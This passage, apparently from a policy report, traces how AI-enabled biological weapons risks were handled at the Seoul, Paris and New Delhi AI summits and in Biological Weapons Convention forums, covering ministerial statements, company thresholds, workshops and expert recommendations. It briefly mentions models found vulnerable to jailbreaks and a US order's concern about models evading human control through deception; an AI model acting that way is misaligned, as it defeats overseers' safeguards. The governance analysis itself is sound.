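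The earlier stages of the exercise are more likely to have had an influence, because the Friends of the Chair circulated their own outline of a hybrid mechanism in June 2024, two months after the webinar. Ahabwe had taken part in Trieste and could have used its lessons in that outline. But States parties were discussing a hybrid before the exercise began, and the hybrid's details do not clearly come from Trieste. For instance, the 25-member committee in Meyer's draft is the same size as the chemical weapons board.

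No working paper or statement by a State party is known to cite the exercise. Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the August and December debates about the mechanism do not mention it either, though they are summaries and may omit a passing reference. TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, announced in late 2024 that a Norwegian working paper had credited it and the IAP for an event in Trieste, and the IAP publicised the same paper. That event was a separate training course on science diplomacy and virus detection, held from 4 to 8 March 2024, a week after the trial panel.

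## The Seoul summit, 2024: biological weapons in the ministers' statement

Three months after the Trieste panel, governments at the second AI summit wrote about biological weapons in much more detail than they had at Bletchley. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In paragraph 1.3, they recognised that an AI model could pose severe risks if it were able "to meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. There is no sign of a side event on the subject at the summit.

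Non-state actors are people and groups that do not act for a government, such as terrorists. The ministers did not define "meaningfully", but the word presumably excludes help that anyone could get from a textbook or a web search. They also called the capability "potential", so they were not claiming that any 2024 model had it.

In the same paragraph, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, such as the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Since 2004, that resolution has obliged every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. At Bletchley, governments had named "biotechnology" as an area of concern without mentioning weapons or the BWC. Both texts count as the fourth degree of official attention, a line in a declaration. But after Seoul, an advocate could quote ministers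 on who might misuse AI, what they might make with it and which treaties applied.

The passage concerns non-state actors and leaves out governments, which the BWC mainly binds. A secret state programme would be better placed than a terrorist group to turn a model's advice into a weapon. The passage also covers only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so it leaves out most biological design tools.

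China did not sign the ministers' statement. Its officials attended the meeting and joined the discussion, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the release does not list China among the signatories. China had accepted the sentence on biotechnology at Bletchley, so that vaguer text is what advocates can quote in Beijing. National leaders had met online the day before the ministers met and issued a declaration from ten countries and the EU. Its full text, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), contains nothing about biology.

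### A promise to set thresholds

The ministers promised to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. In its press release, the UK government called this the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds, and said the thresholds could cover, for example, a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

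For biology, a threshold might be a test result. Evaluators could give beginners laboratory planning tasks, let half of the beginners use the model, and call the model dangerous if that half did much better. Governments would first have to agree on who counts as a beginner, which harmless tasks can stand in for making a weapon, and how large a difference is too large. The ministers did not settle these questions. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, less than nine months away, which set a deadline but did not oblige anyone to adopt the proposals. They also stressed the importance of "multilateral discussion", but did not promise to raise the subject in Geneva.

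### The companies and the institutes

The companies' promises were firmer, though voluntary. On 21 May, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to commitments on their most advanced models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the text. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

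The commitments do not mention biology. The closest link is a clause under which thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". All 16 companies have their headquarters in countries that belong to the BWC, so the clause arguably covers the convention. But the BWC would be little help to a company choosing a threshold, because it bans weapons based on their purpose and contains no measure of how much knowledge an AI model can safely give its users.

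Companies later treated biology as a central case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among companies, not governments, on a core threshold for biological capabilities. The Forum, an industry body that had attended the Seoul summit, published the brief three months after the Paris summit.

More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers have released some models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is close to the test the ministers described, but it is hard to credit Seoul with these safeguards because some companies had started earlier. OpenAI's head of global affairs noted that the company had adopted its own framework in 2023 in the UK government's press release announcing the commitments,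 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

The leaders in Seoul also agreed to link their AI safety institutes. In an annex to their declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU set out a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They suggested that members might exchange or jointly create evaluations and datasets, and share information about what models can do. By then, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own institutes, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an overview by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

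This text does not mention biology either, so the network, though lasting, had no written remit to cover it. However, Britain's institute already worked on biosecurity and could now compare its methods with those of other countries. The network also gave nonprofits a small group of officials to approach, and the institutes later met biosecurity experts alongside the Paris summit.

### What nonprofits did

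The official programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) guidance has no session on biology, and no nonprofit appears to have held an event on the subject in Seoul that week. There was less reason to hold one than at Bletchley, because the leaders met by video and CSIS called the gathering a "mini summit" with lower attendance. South Korea's foreign ministry also held its own conference, the AI Global Forum, at the same venue on 22 May, with mostly the same people attending. South Korea co-hosted a separate meeting on the BWC in Seoul that November, which the UN announced in *UN, Republic of Korea to Host Twenty-Third Joint Conference on Disarmament*.

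Nonprofits that specialise in biological risk were also missing from the summit. Neither NTI nor the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is on the participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) guidance, although the Centre was on the government's list for Bletchley. The civil society groups that did attend, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute, mostly work on AI in general.

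In an update on its work from March to May 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reported contributing to a London roundtable on AI safety before the summit with Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister. The Centre listed the roundtable with its biosecurity work, so biology may have come up, but it did not describe the discussion.

In the same months, the Centre published a paper on how the British government should deal with misuse of AI-enabled biological tools. It was also advising Donelan's ministry on frontier AI regulation and finishing a brief for the ministry on how developers should manage risk.

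The Centre also commented on a draft of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which governments had commissioned at Bletchley to provide a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report, and 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and its acknowledgements thank the Centre, among others, for support and feedback. The report listed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks that could emerge as models improved, but it found no clear biological threat from the models then available and did not assess chemical risks.

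The only nonprofit request on these weapons on record from the summit concerned that omission. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, spoke during the ministers' session on 22 May. He asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, test continuously for signs that models were approaching them, and prepare joint responses. He also recommended adding chemistry and other hazardous fields to the scientific report's section on dual-use science (research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends), which dealt only with the misuse of biology.

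The final version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covers both chemical and biological weapons in that section. Tse's speech came early enough to have contributed to this change. But the gap was easy to spot, and the ministers had mentioned both kinds of weapons in the statement they issued that day. Tse's colleague Kwan Yee Ng was already a member of the report's writing group and could have suggested the change directly, so the speech was at most one of the ways Concordia asked for it.

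Other groups focused on different dangers or on the companies. The *AI Summit South Korea briefing* from ICFG, a Brussels think tank, highlighted AI that could devise and carry out long-term plans. When the UK government announced the company commitments, it published supportive quotes from several nonprofits, including METR, which tests AI models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of the quotes mentioned biology.

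### Where the wording probably came from

Ministers in Seoul wrote more about biology than governments had at Bletchley. They should have written less if side events were the main way for biology to get into summit texts, so someone must have pressed for the detail by another route. The most likely candidates are officials, the scientists behind the interim report and nonprofits that advised governments in private.

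There is more evidence for the officials than for anyone else. Sunak had already paired chemical with biological weapons in his October 2023 speech. President Biden's executive order, issued four days later, singled out models that might help non-experts acquire such weapons or might evade human control through deception. In Seoul, the ministers addressed the same two dangers in consecutive paragraphs. Their wording also resembles that of Resolution 1540, on non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons "and their means of delivery". These phrases are standard in arms control, so they are not enough to identify a particular author, but they suggest that someone with a non-proliferation background worked on the text.

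British officials also had their own technical evidence, because Britain's AI Safety Institute had published its first test results shortly before the summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported that all five models tested were highly vulnerable to "jailbreaks", simple ways of getting round their safeguards. The institute also found that several models answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. These are the sciences behind both kinds of weapon in the statement, though answering questions about them is a long way from making a weapon.

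Governments had probably agreed on the text before the ministers met. Eight of the 27 signatories, including Mexico and Nigeria, are not on the UK government's list of participants. Unless the list is incomplete, those eight must have approved the statement from their capitals, and a speech or panel in Seoul is unlikely to have changed it.

The interim report seems a less likely source. British officials could have drawn on it early because their AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat, and the ministers welcomed the report elsewhere in their statement. But the report had not assessed chemical weapons, so it gave the ministers no grounds for mentioning them. It may have encouraged them to be cautious, since they wrote only of potential capabilities and called for more empirical data on certain risks.

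Private advice is harder to rule out. Donelan was openly looking for ideas, and she told companies at an event run by the trade association techUK that she wanted their conversation to shape the government's approach to Seoul. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had expertise in biology, access to her and a contract-like role advising her ministry. Its brief on managing the risks of frontier AI dealt with much the same problem as the thresholds. But its main published proposal on biology that spring concerned specialised biological tools, and the ministers left most of those out of their statement. The Centre may have helped with the statement's general approach to risk, but there is no sign that it supplied the passage on weapons.

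Earlier work by nonprofits may also have had a delayed effect. British officials had relied on NTI's report when they prepared for Bletchley, and many of them probably worked on Seoul too. They could have used ideas from the report in 2024 without NTI repeating them.

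## The Paris summit, 2025: a workshop for AI safety institutes and biosecurity experts

In May 2024, ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on danger thresholds for AI models ready before the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris. On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, about 25 specialists discussed what such thresholds might look like for biology. NTI ran the workshop with RAND, an American policy research nonprofit. NTI calls it an official side event, so the French hosts presumably approved it. It was a working meeting, unlike the public launch NTI held in London in 2023.

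### The people in the room

Jaime Yassif, the head of NTI's biology programme, chaired the workshop with Sella Nevo, the director of RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats. They brought together policymakers, experts from AI safety institutes, AI model developers and biosecurity specialists. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, an institute has to know which laboratory steps beginners usually fail at, and biosecurity specialists know that better than software testers do.

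NTI and RAND wanted the day to produce a shared framework for the thresholds at which AI would pose unacceptable biological risks, a research agenda on technical guardrails against misuse, and ways for the institutes to cooperate and share resources. According to RAND's web page about the project, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, the organisers sent out questionnaires beforehand and held a session on each of these subjects.

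RAND published proceedings on 24 September 2025, seven months after the workshop. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as coming from "advanced industrial economies". The phrase is vague, but it probably excludes India, which co-chaired the summit, and most of Africa and Latin America. It may also exclude China. NTI had recruited more widely for the first meeting of its AI-Bio Forum, held online in April 2024, which experts from China, India and Nigeria attended. The Paris group may have been narrower partly because rich countries had set up most of the AI safety institutes.

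The narrow membership was a weakness in a meeting about shared thresholds. A threshold agreed by institutes and companies in a few rich countries does not bind a developer elsewhere whose model is nearly as capable. Weeks before the meeting, the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled American developers with what *AI Action summit in Paris* (Soder, 2025) called "spectacular breakthroughs".

### How an if–then rule works

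Participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable signs of danger. RAND reports strong support for "if–then" rules, under which a developer applies a safeguard agreed on in advance if its model shows a certain measured ability.

A rule like this relies on a test result instead of an estimate of the total risk, which would be much harder to obtain. To calculate the total risk, a government would need to know how many people might try to misuse a model, how likely each of them was to succeed and how much harm would follow. Nobody had good figures for any of this in 2025. RAND noted that scientists and policymakers did not fully understand how capable the best models were, or how much harm they could enable.

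For example, an institute might recruit 60 volunteers without laboratory training and ask them to make harmless baker's yeast produce a protein that glows green. Half could use a new AI model, and the other half could use only a search engine. The developer would have agreed beforehand that if the model raised the success rate by at least 30 percentage points, the model would give detailed laboratory help only to users whose identity and employer the developer had checked.

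Six of the 30 volunteers with the search engine succeed (20%), compared with 18 of the 30 with the model (60%). The difference is 40 percentage points, so the developer has to introduce the checks before it releases the model. If only 12 of the model's users had succeeded, the difference would have been 20 points, and the developer could have released the model without the checks.

Such a rule can go wrong in several ways. With groups this small, the margin of error is about plus or minus 23 points, so in both versions of the story the true difference could be above or below 30. The institute would need more volunteers, or the agreement would have to specify what happens when a result is unclear. The 30-point threshold is also arbitrary, and a developer will usually prefer a higher one. Finally, yeast is easy to work with, so a beginner's success with it is weak evidence that they could work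 with a dangerous microbe.

That last problem affects any proxy test, which substitutes a harmless task for a dangerous one. Institutes have to use proxies because no responsible institute would let volunteers attempt the dangerous task. The participants in Paris called for safe environments for running these tests, and for institutions to develop the methods together. They wanted to test specialised biological tools as well as general models, and to cover misuse that would disrupt health care or public infrastructure.

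An if–then rule is harder to apply to the specialised tools. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can add a safeguard after a bad test result, but a university group that has put its tool online for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so it has to test the tool before releasing it.

Participants also wanted the AI and biosecurity communities to share information in ways that protect privacy. An AI company might notice a user asking odd questions about a toxin, and a DNA supplier might notice an odd order from the same person. Neither observation may be alarming by itself, and the two firms currently have little reason to tell each other. A shared warning system could connect the two observations, but it would also pass on data about customers who are nearly all innocent. Participants also proposed access controls, secure computing and audits, which Attal-Juncqua and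 colleagues list as technical solutions for developers and others to build together.

### NTI's account and RAND's

NTI reported that participants stressed that technical experts should agree on "red lines" for biological capabilities and that policymakers would then have to support them. RAND, its co-organiser, wrote mainly about indicators, triggers and responses.

A red line is usually stricter than an if–then rule. Crossing a red line is unacceptable, whereas an if–then rule may require only closer monitoring. One can write a red line as an if–then rule, with "do not release the model" as the response. But the choice of term still matters, because a government that would accept graduated safeguards might well refuse to support a ban.

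NTI also wrote much more about the institutes, whose experts saw value in a comprehensive research agenda on guardrails and agreed that help from outside government would be useful. RAND took a broader view and listed eight actions on its project page, including flexible "coalitions of the willing", contact points at bodies such as the World Health Organization, unified safety frameworks, scenario planning and clearer communication about risk. RAND acknowledged that the measures would need sustained funding, but its list does not assign any of them to a particular safety institute.

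Both organisers had an interest in presenting the workshop as productive. NTI reported that participants discussed its own AIxBio Global Forum as one way for the institutes to cooperate. RAND reported that participants valued its partnership with NTI and urged more such efforts.

RAND was too dismissive of the Biological Weapons Convention. Its project page described the treaty as "not well-suited" to the challenges of AI because it predates them. But the treaty's ban already covers weapons designed with AI, and when the workshop met, the Working Group in Geneva was negotiating over the real gaps, which are verification and scientific advice. None of RAND's eight actions involves raising AI with the Working Group.

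### DNA screening

A DNA supplier that screens its orders well can stop a dangerous order even if every test of the AI model missed the danger. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body that promotes biosecurity standards, works on this kind of screening.

An international standard for this, ISO 20688-2, already exists. It covers the quality of synthetic genes and gene fragments and includes a section on biosafety and biosecurity. Peresson (2025) described the standard's limits in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a slide presentation that covers IBBIS's work. The standard applies to suppliers of double-stranded DNA, who are expected to check both the customer and the sequence. Peresson's slide gives 50 base pairs, or "letters" of DNA, as the length for sequence checks. But the standard contains few details about how to do either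 check, so two suppliers could both claim to follow it and still make different decisions about the same order.

IBBIS is responding mostly with technical work. It is evaluating the biosecurity parts of the standard, writing supplementary guidance for suppliers, mapping their current practices, and holding international workshops to build agreement. Peresson noted that uptake of the existing tools varies.

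NTI has worked on the related problem of AI-designed sequences that do not resemble any known pathogen. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a metadata project in which a biological design tool would record how someone used it, and a DNA supplier could check the record when it received the order. This should help with customers whose tools keep such records, but it would help less against a careful attacker, who could choose a tool that doesn't. The supplier would then have to judge the sequence by its predicted function.

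### The governments' statement

None of this appears in the main text that governments published at the summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains nothing about biology, weapons or the BWC, and it lacks the proposals on thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul. The signatories commended the earlier summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity".

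A note at the head of the version reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This does little to explain why the statement leaves out biology, because ministers in Seoul had written about biological weapons, and a terrorist who gets help from a commercial chatbot is misusing a civil product.

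The workshop, held on 11 February, came too late to change the text in any case. EU governments began a written approval procedure on 5 February, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that it finished the next day with every delegation in favour. On 7 February the Council circulated the text that leaders were to adopt in Paris, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with a minor change to the title.

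France had also chosen a much broader agenda than Britain's, so biology shared it with many more subjects than at Bletchley. Soder, a researcher at the think tank interface, wrote just before the summit that the focus had shifted towards innovation, culture and the use of AI in public services, although the risks in biotechnology were growing. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), the French nonprofit that helped to coordinate outside groups, reported that its own summit events covered cyberattacks, disinformation in Africa, economic development and the protection of children. It also showed 50 projects in the Grand Palais, chosen from 770 submissions.

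The Canadian government lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States are not on the list.

In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a minister, explained why Britain had refused to sign the declaration. She wrote that Britain agreed with much of it but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Those questions may have included biological weapons, since British officials had put them on the Bletchley programme, but Twycross did not mention such weapons. She mentioned separate agreements that Britain had signed in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability, but none on biology.

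The United States gave no reasons for not signing the declaration, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. People usually infer the reason from Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". If that was the objection, a paragraph on biological thresholds would probably have made the United States less likely to sign.

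### Whether the institutes took up the proposals

No AI safety institute is known to have adopted a threshold, test or research agenda because of the Paris workshop. NTI reported agreement that outside help would be useful, but this does not commit anyone to act. The benefits of such meetings are often informal. An official who met a virologist in Paris may consult her when designing a test, and neither is likely to publish that.

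Even if an institute announced an if–then rule, it would be hard to trace the rule to the Paris workshop, which seems to have endorsed an idea that was already spreading. The companies' Seoul commitments were already if–then rules, though they weren't called that. The US National Academies came to a similar view in a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which preferred the if–then approach to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks, according to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia blog post.

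NTI's later working groups discussed risk assessment and evaluations, as well as safeguards for biological design tools. RAND and the organisation Helena held a workshop in Washington on 14 and 15 January 2026, described in RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*. The 22 participants, including AI researchers, biotechnology executives and ethicists, worked in small teams on ways to reduce the risk at different stages, from the model to the supply chain. These meetings are evidence that NTI and RAND continued their work after the Paris summit, but weaker evidence of any change in government policy.

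### New Delhi, February 2026

Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, NTI's Yassif had welcomed the attention to biosecurity on the agenda. But ahead of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which followed Paris, her colleague Greg Butchello wrote that AI and biology still weren't getting the attention they needed.

Butchello asked governments and science funders to give developers incentives to build safeguards into their biological tools, for instance by requiring safeguards in the projects they fund and covering the cost. He also asked governments to regulate according to risk, with strict oversight of the most dangerous capabilities and lighter oversight elsewhere. He addressed the second request partly to India, which he thought could build such rules from the start and set an example for other developing countries. He tied both requests to the host's theme of "Safe & Trusted AI", which was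 sensible because biology has no theme of its own.

The declaration met neither request. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not mention biology, and its section on science is about removing barriers to AI research. On safety, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the fairly short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

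That may be why so many governments could accept it. The embassy lists the EU, a UN agricultural fund and 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it avoided hard questions about security, but the declaration Britain endorsed a year later avoided them at least as much.

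Drafting was again well advanced before the summit. EU delegations had a revised text by 10 February, eight days before the summit officially began, according to the date on the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

Biology came up in a panel on 20 February, the day after governments met for the summit. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) includes a transcript. A biosecurity specialist on the panel said there were probably more than 1,500 biological design tools, a figure he credited to RAND, and that these tools were moving part of the risk from the laboratory to the design stage. Building inspections and controls on material transfers do not cover that stage.

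He also raised a problem that participants from rich countries might have missed in Paris. India's laboratories vary greatly in their resources, and he thought a single authority in Delhi could not oversee them all. He wanted to train and equip the biosafety and information-security officers who already work in some institutions. Another speaker favoured testing tools before release, because afterwards "the danger is already out there", and wanted different levels of access for different users. The speaker credited RAND Europe's risk index for biological tools with the idea of structured assessments, and warned against treating open-source software as dangerous in itself, since poorer countries depend on it.

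These proposals are close to those of the Paris workshop, and the mention of RAND Europe shows that its research had reached people at the summit. But that research was separate, and the panel was no more likely than the workshop to affect the governments' text.

### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will be in Geneva, where the BWC's meetings are held. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced this in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* gives the Geneva dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the venue as Palexpo, an exhibition centre. The organisers plan to hold the summit back to back with AI for Good, a yearly UN conference on practical uses of AI.

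The Swiss government set the direction of the 2027 Geneva AI summit in August 2026. It put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the plans and expects to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit has two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Biological misuse would fit under the second, as would dozens of other subjects.

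Holding the summit in Geneva could help nonprofits, because some arms-control diplomats who follow the BWC already live there and the treaty's Tenth Review Conference is due the same year. The two processes are still separate, since the ministries that send people to AI summits often don't negotiate on biological weapons. If the Swiss prepare their declaration the way the French and Indians did, the wording will be largely fixed by early June. An organisation that wants the declaration to mention biology would do better to approach Gianotti's team in the winter than to hold an event during summit week.

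## Expert recommendations launched in Geneva, 2025

Two groups of experts advised BWC delegates on AI and biology in 2025. NTI presented a statement from its AIxBio Global Forum on 13 August, during the Working Group's sixth session. INHR, a US-registered organisation with a branch in Geneva, launched twenty recommendations to governments on 12 December, the last day of the seventh session. Chinese and American experts contributed to both texts, which made them more appealing in a body that needs every delegation's consent.

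NTI had tried to interest the same delegates two years earlier with a side event called *The Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*. The UN's timetable lists the event on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after NTI launched its report in London. A summary of the report's recommendations was on the programme.

NTI also invited three doctoral students who had won a competition for young researchers. According to NTI's *Introducing the Winners of the 2023 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition*, they wanted developers to build biosecurity into every stage of biotechnology. They also proposed that States parties review science and technology systematically, a process the States parties had decided a year earlier to develop. Finally, they called for wide adoption of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct that governments had already been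 discussing in Geneva.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

The London report had recommended an international forum on AI and biology, and NTI set one up in 2024. Biosecurity experts, staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and representatives of multilateral institutions attended the first meeting, held online on 10 and 11 April. Participants wanted to include countries without advanced AI. According to NTI, one of them said that the benefits would require investment but the risks would come without it.

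NTI then had to decide what kind of body the Forum should be. Its *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals White Paper* (2024) compared existing organisations and recommended that the Forum work independently at first, like the World Economic Forum or IBBIS, the body that promotes biosecurity standards. The Forum would develop practical tools in the short term and norms in the long term. The paper also noted that a body without official ties to the UN or a similar institution may have limited reach. Presenting the Forum's work at the BWC was one way to extend that reach.

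The Forum has more than 25 members and two technical working groups. The group on biological design tools met on 25 September 2024, and the group on risk assessment and evaluations met on 17 October. More than 50 experts took part across the two meetings. According to NTI, the evaluations group wanted standard tests of AI models and a larger role for outside testers. It also took on horizon scanning, or watching for technical advances that could change the risk. The groups pass their results to the full Forum, which can issue statements and recommendations.

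### The statement of July 2025

The July 2025 version of the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, dated some weeks before the Geneva event, had 40 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report for the AI summits; Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic. NTI's web version has 43 names. All signed as individuals, and according to a note, their affiliations do not imply that their employers agree.

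Most of the statement describes dangers. It raises the familiar fears that AI could spread dangerous know-how and extend what experts can make, and also warns that AI could weaken defences such as outbreak detection, medicines and the screening of DNA orders. The signatories also worried about AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision and were beginning to work with laboratory robots. Such an agent might accidentally create a hazard while pursuing a legitimate scientific goal.

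This was more alarming than NTI's 2023 report, which had found it unclear whether AI tools would ever reliably design something as complex as a pathogen. The 2025 signatories thought that attackers might be able to design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones "within the next few years" if developers did not build sufficient guardrails, though they conceded that the timing was uncertain. Sarah Carter, Nicole Wheeler and Jaime Yassif had worked on the earlier report and also signed the statement, so they had evidently become more worried. The statement cites no experiments to support the forecast.

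The signatories' only request was for governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms and technical guardrails. They did not say who should do what, and they did not mention the BWC.

The specific requests come from NTI's press announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI made them in its own name, and the signatories may not all support them. It asked governments and private funders to pay for guardrails for biological AI tools, and organisations that fund the life sciences to consider safety and security when they choose projects. It also asked governments to spread best practices, once they exist, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. NTI made no separate request of companies or scientists, who would be affected mainly through conditions on their funding.

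Three of the signatories spoke at the side event in August, according to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025): Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. None of them represented a government. Teran had also worked for NTI as a consultant, and Tse had addressed ministers in Seoul the year before.

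CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) shows that the group had set aside 13 and 14 August for scientific and technological developments. NTI chose well in holding its event during the lunch break on 13 August, because a delegate could have heard the panel and raised the statement in the main hall half an hour later. The dates in NTI (2025) show that NTI's second event of the session, on transparency in bioscience, fell on a day meant for compliance and verification.

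### How experts from rival states write a text together

INHR's recommendations came out of an unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call "track 2". Participants in these dialogues are usually academics, former officials and retired officers who hold no government post but know people who do. They can suggest a compromise, hear the objections and drop it, whereas a serving diplomat who suggests one may commit her government to it, or at least have to explain herself at home.

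The method is most useful when official positions are still unsettled. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) says the think tank's own long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University explored new issues before the two governments had fully worked out their views. Participants can then report home on what the other side might accept. The talks can also run alongside official ones. In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. At about the same time, experts from both countries met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

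That was probably the dialogue INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, since INHR's participants were in Thailand the same month. The dialogue is mainly about the safety of military AI and has participants from thirteen countries, including Russia and India. Agreement on details is slow. American, Chinese and other experts spent nearly two years discussing and revising a paper on testing military AI systems (CNAS, 2024).

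INHR's work on biology took almost as long. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a biology working group, which met in Thailand, the United States and online. During 2025 the group consulted specialists at the AI for Good summit and BWC meetings in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The draft therefore reached AI developers and Chinese experts as well as arms-control diplomats. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work.

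The recommendations carry less authority because the participants took part as individuals. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) states that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of all of them. CNAS helped draft it but never endorses such documents as an institution. Fourteen organisations, including INHR, endorsed the version that UNODA posted with the papers for the December meetings. Among them were Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the United Service Institution of India and St Petersburg State University.

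A second, undated version from INHR has the same twenty recommendations but does not list St Petersburg State University as an endorser, which leaves no Russian institution endorsing the text. It adds two organisations, Pour Demain and AI Safety Asia. This version is probably the later one, since it lacks a stray comma that appears in the other. INHR gives no reason for the change in endorsers.

### INHR's twenty recommendations

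INHR addressed all twenty recommendations to governments. They cover general-purpose AI models and models trained on biological data, but address only dangers that could have a global impact. This narrow focus was sensible because participants who disagree about how to regulate everyday research can still agree on preventing human-caused pandemics.

The largest group of recommendations concerns testing. One is that governments should be able to run "red-teaming" exercises, in which experts act as attackers to look for dangerous capabilities, followed by "blue-teaming", in which others fix the weaknesses. INHR recommended harmless proxy tests where necessary, so that nobody builds a dangerous virus just to check a design produced by a model.

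INHR also wanted testers to examine combinations of tools. A chatbot that knows little about protein design may pass a test on its own, but connecting it to a design tool and a robotic laboratory may allow the combination to do things that none of the three could do alone. A government that tests each product separately could approve all three without detecting this danger.

INHR's recommendations were firmer on DNA synthesis than on AI models that anyone can download. It said governments should establish screening policies for companies that sell synthetic DNA, for their customers, and for manufacturers of desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own. Laboratories with these machines do not have to place an order that a supplier could refuse. For downloadable models, INHR only asked governments to consider "under what circumstances" regulation might be appropriate. Some participants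 may have wanted a stronger recommendation and others none at all, but INHR does not describe the negotiation.

Recommendation 17, the only one that mentions the BWC, is for governments to strengthen the treaty by "considering the creation of a process or mechanism" to give States parties scientific support on the risks of AI and other new technologies. Governments had already agreed to more than this in 2022, and by December 2025 the Working Group's chair had written a draft decision to establish such a mechanism. INHR could have asked delegates to adopt that draft, or to make sure AI experts could sit on the mechanism's committee.

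| Text | Addressee | Action asked | Role given to the BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the AIxBio Global Forum | Governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society together | Develop governance mechanisms and technical guardrails | None |
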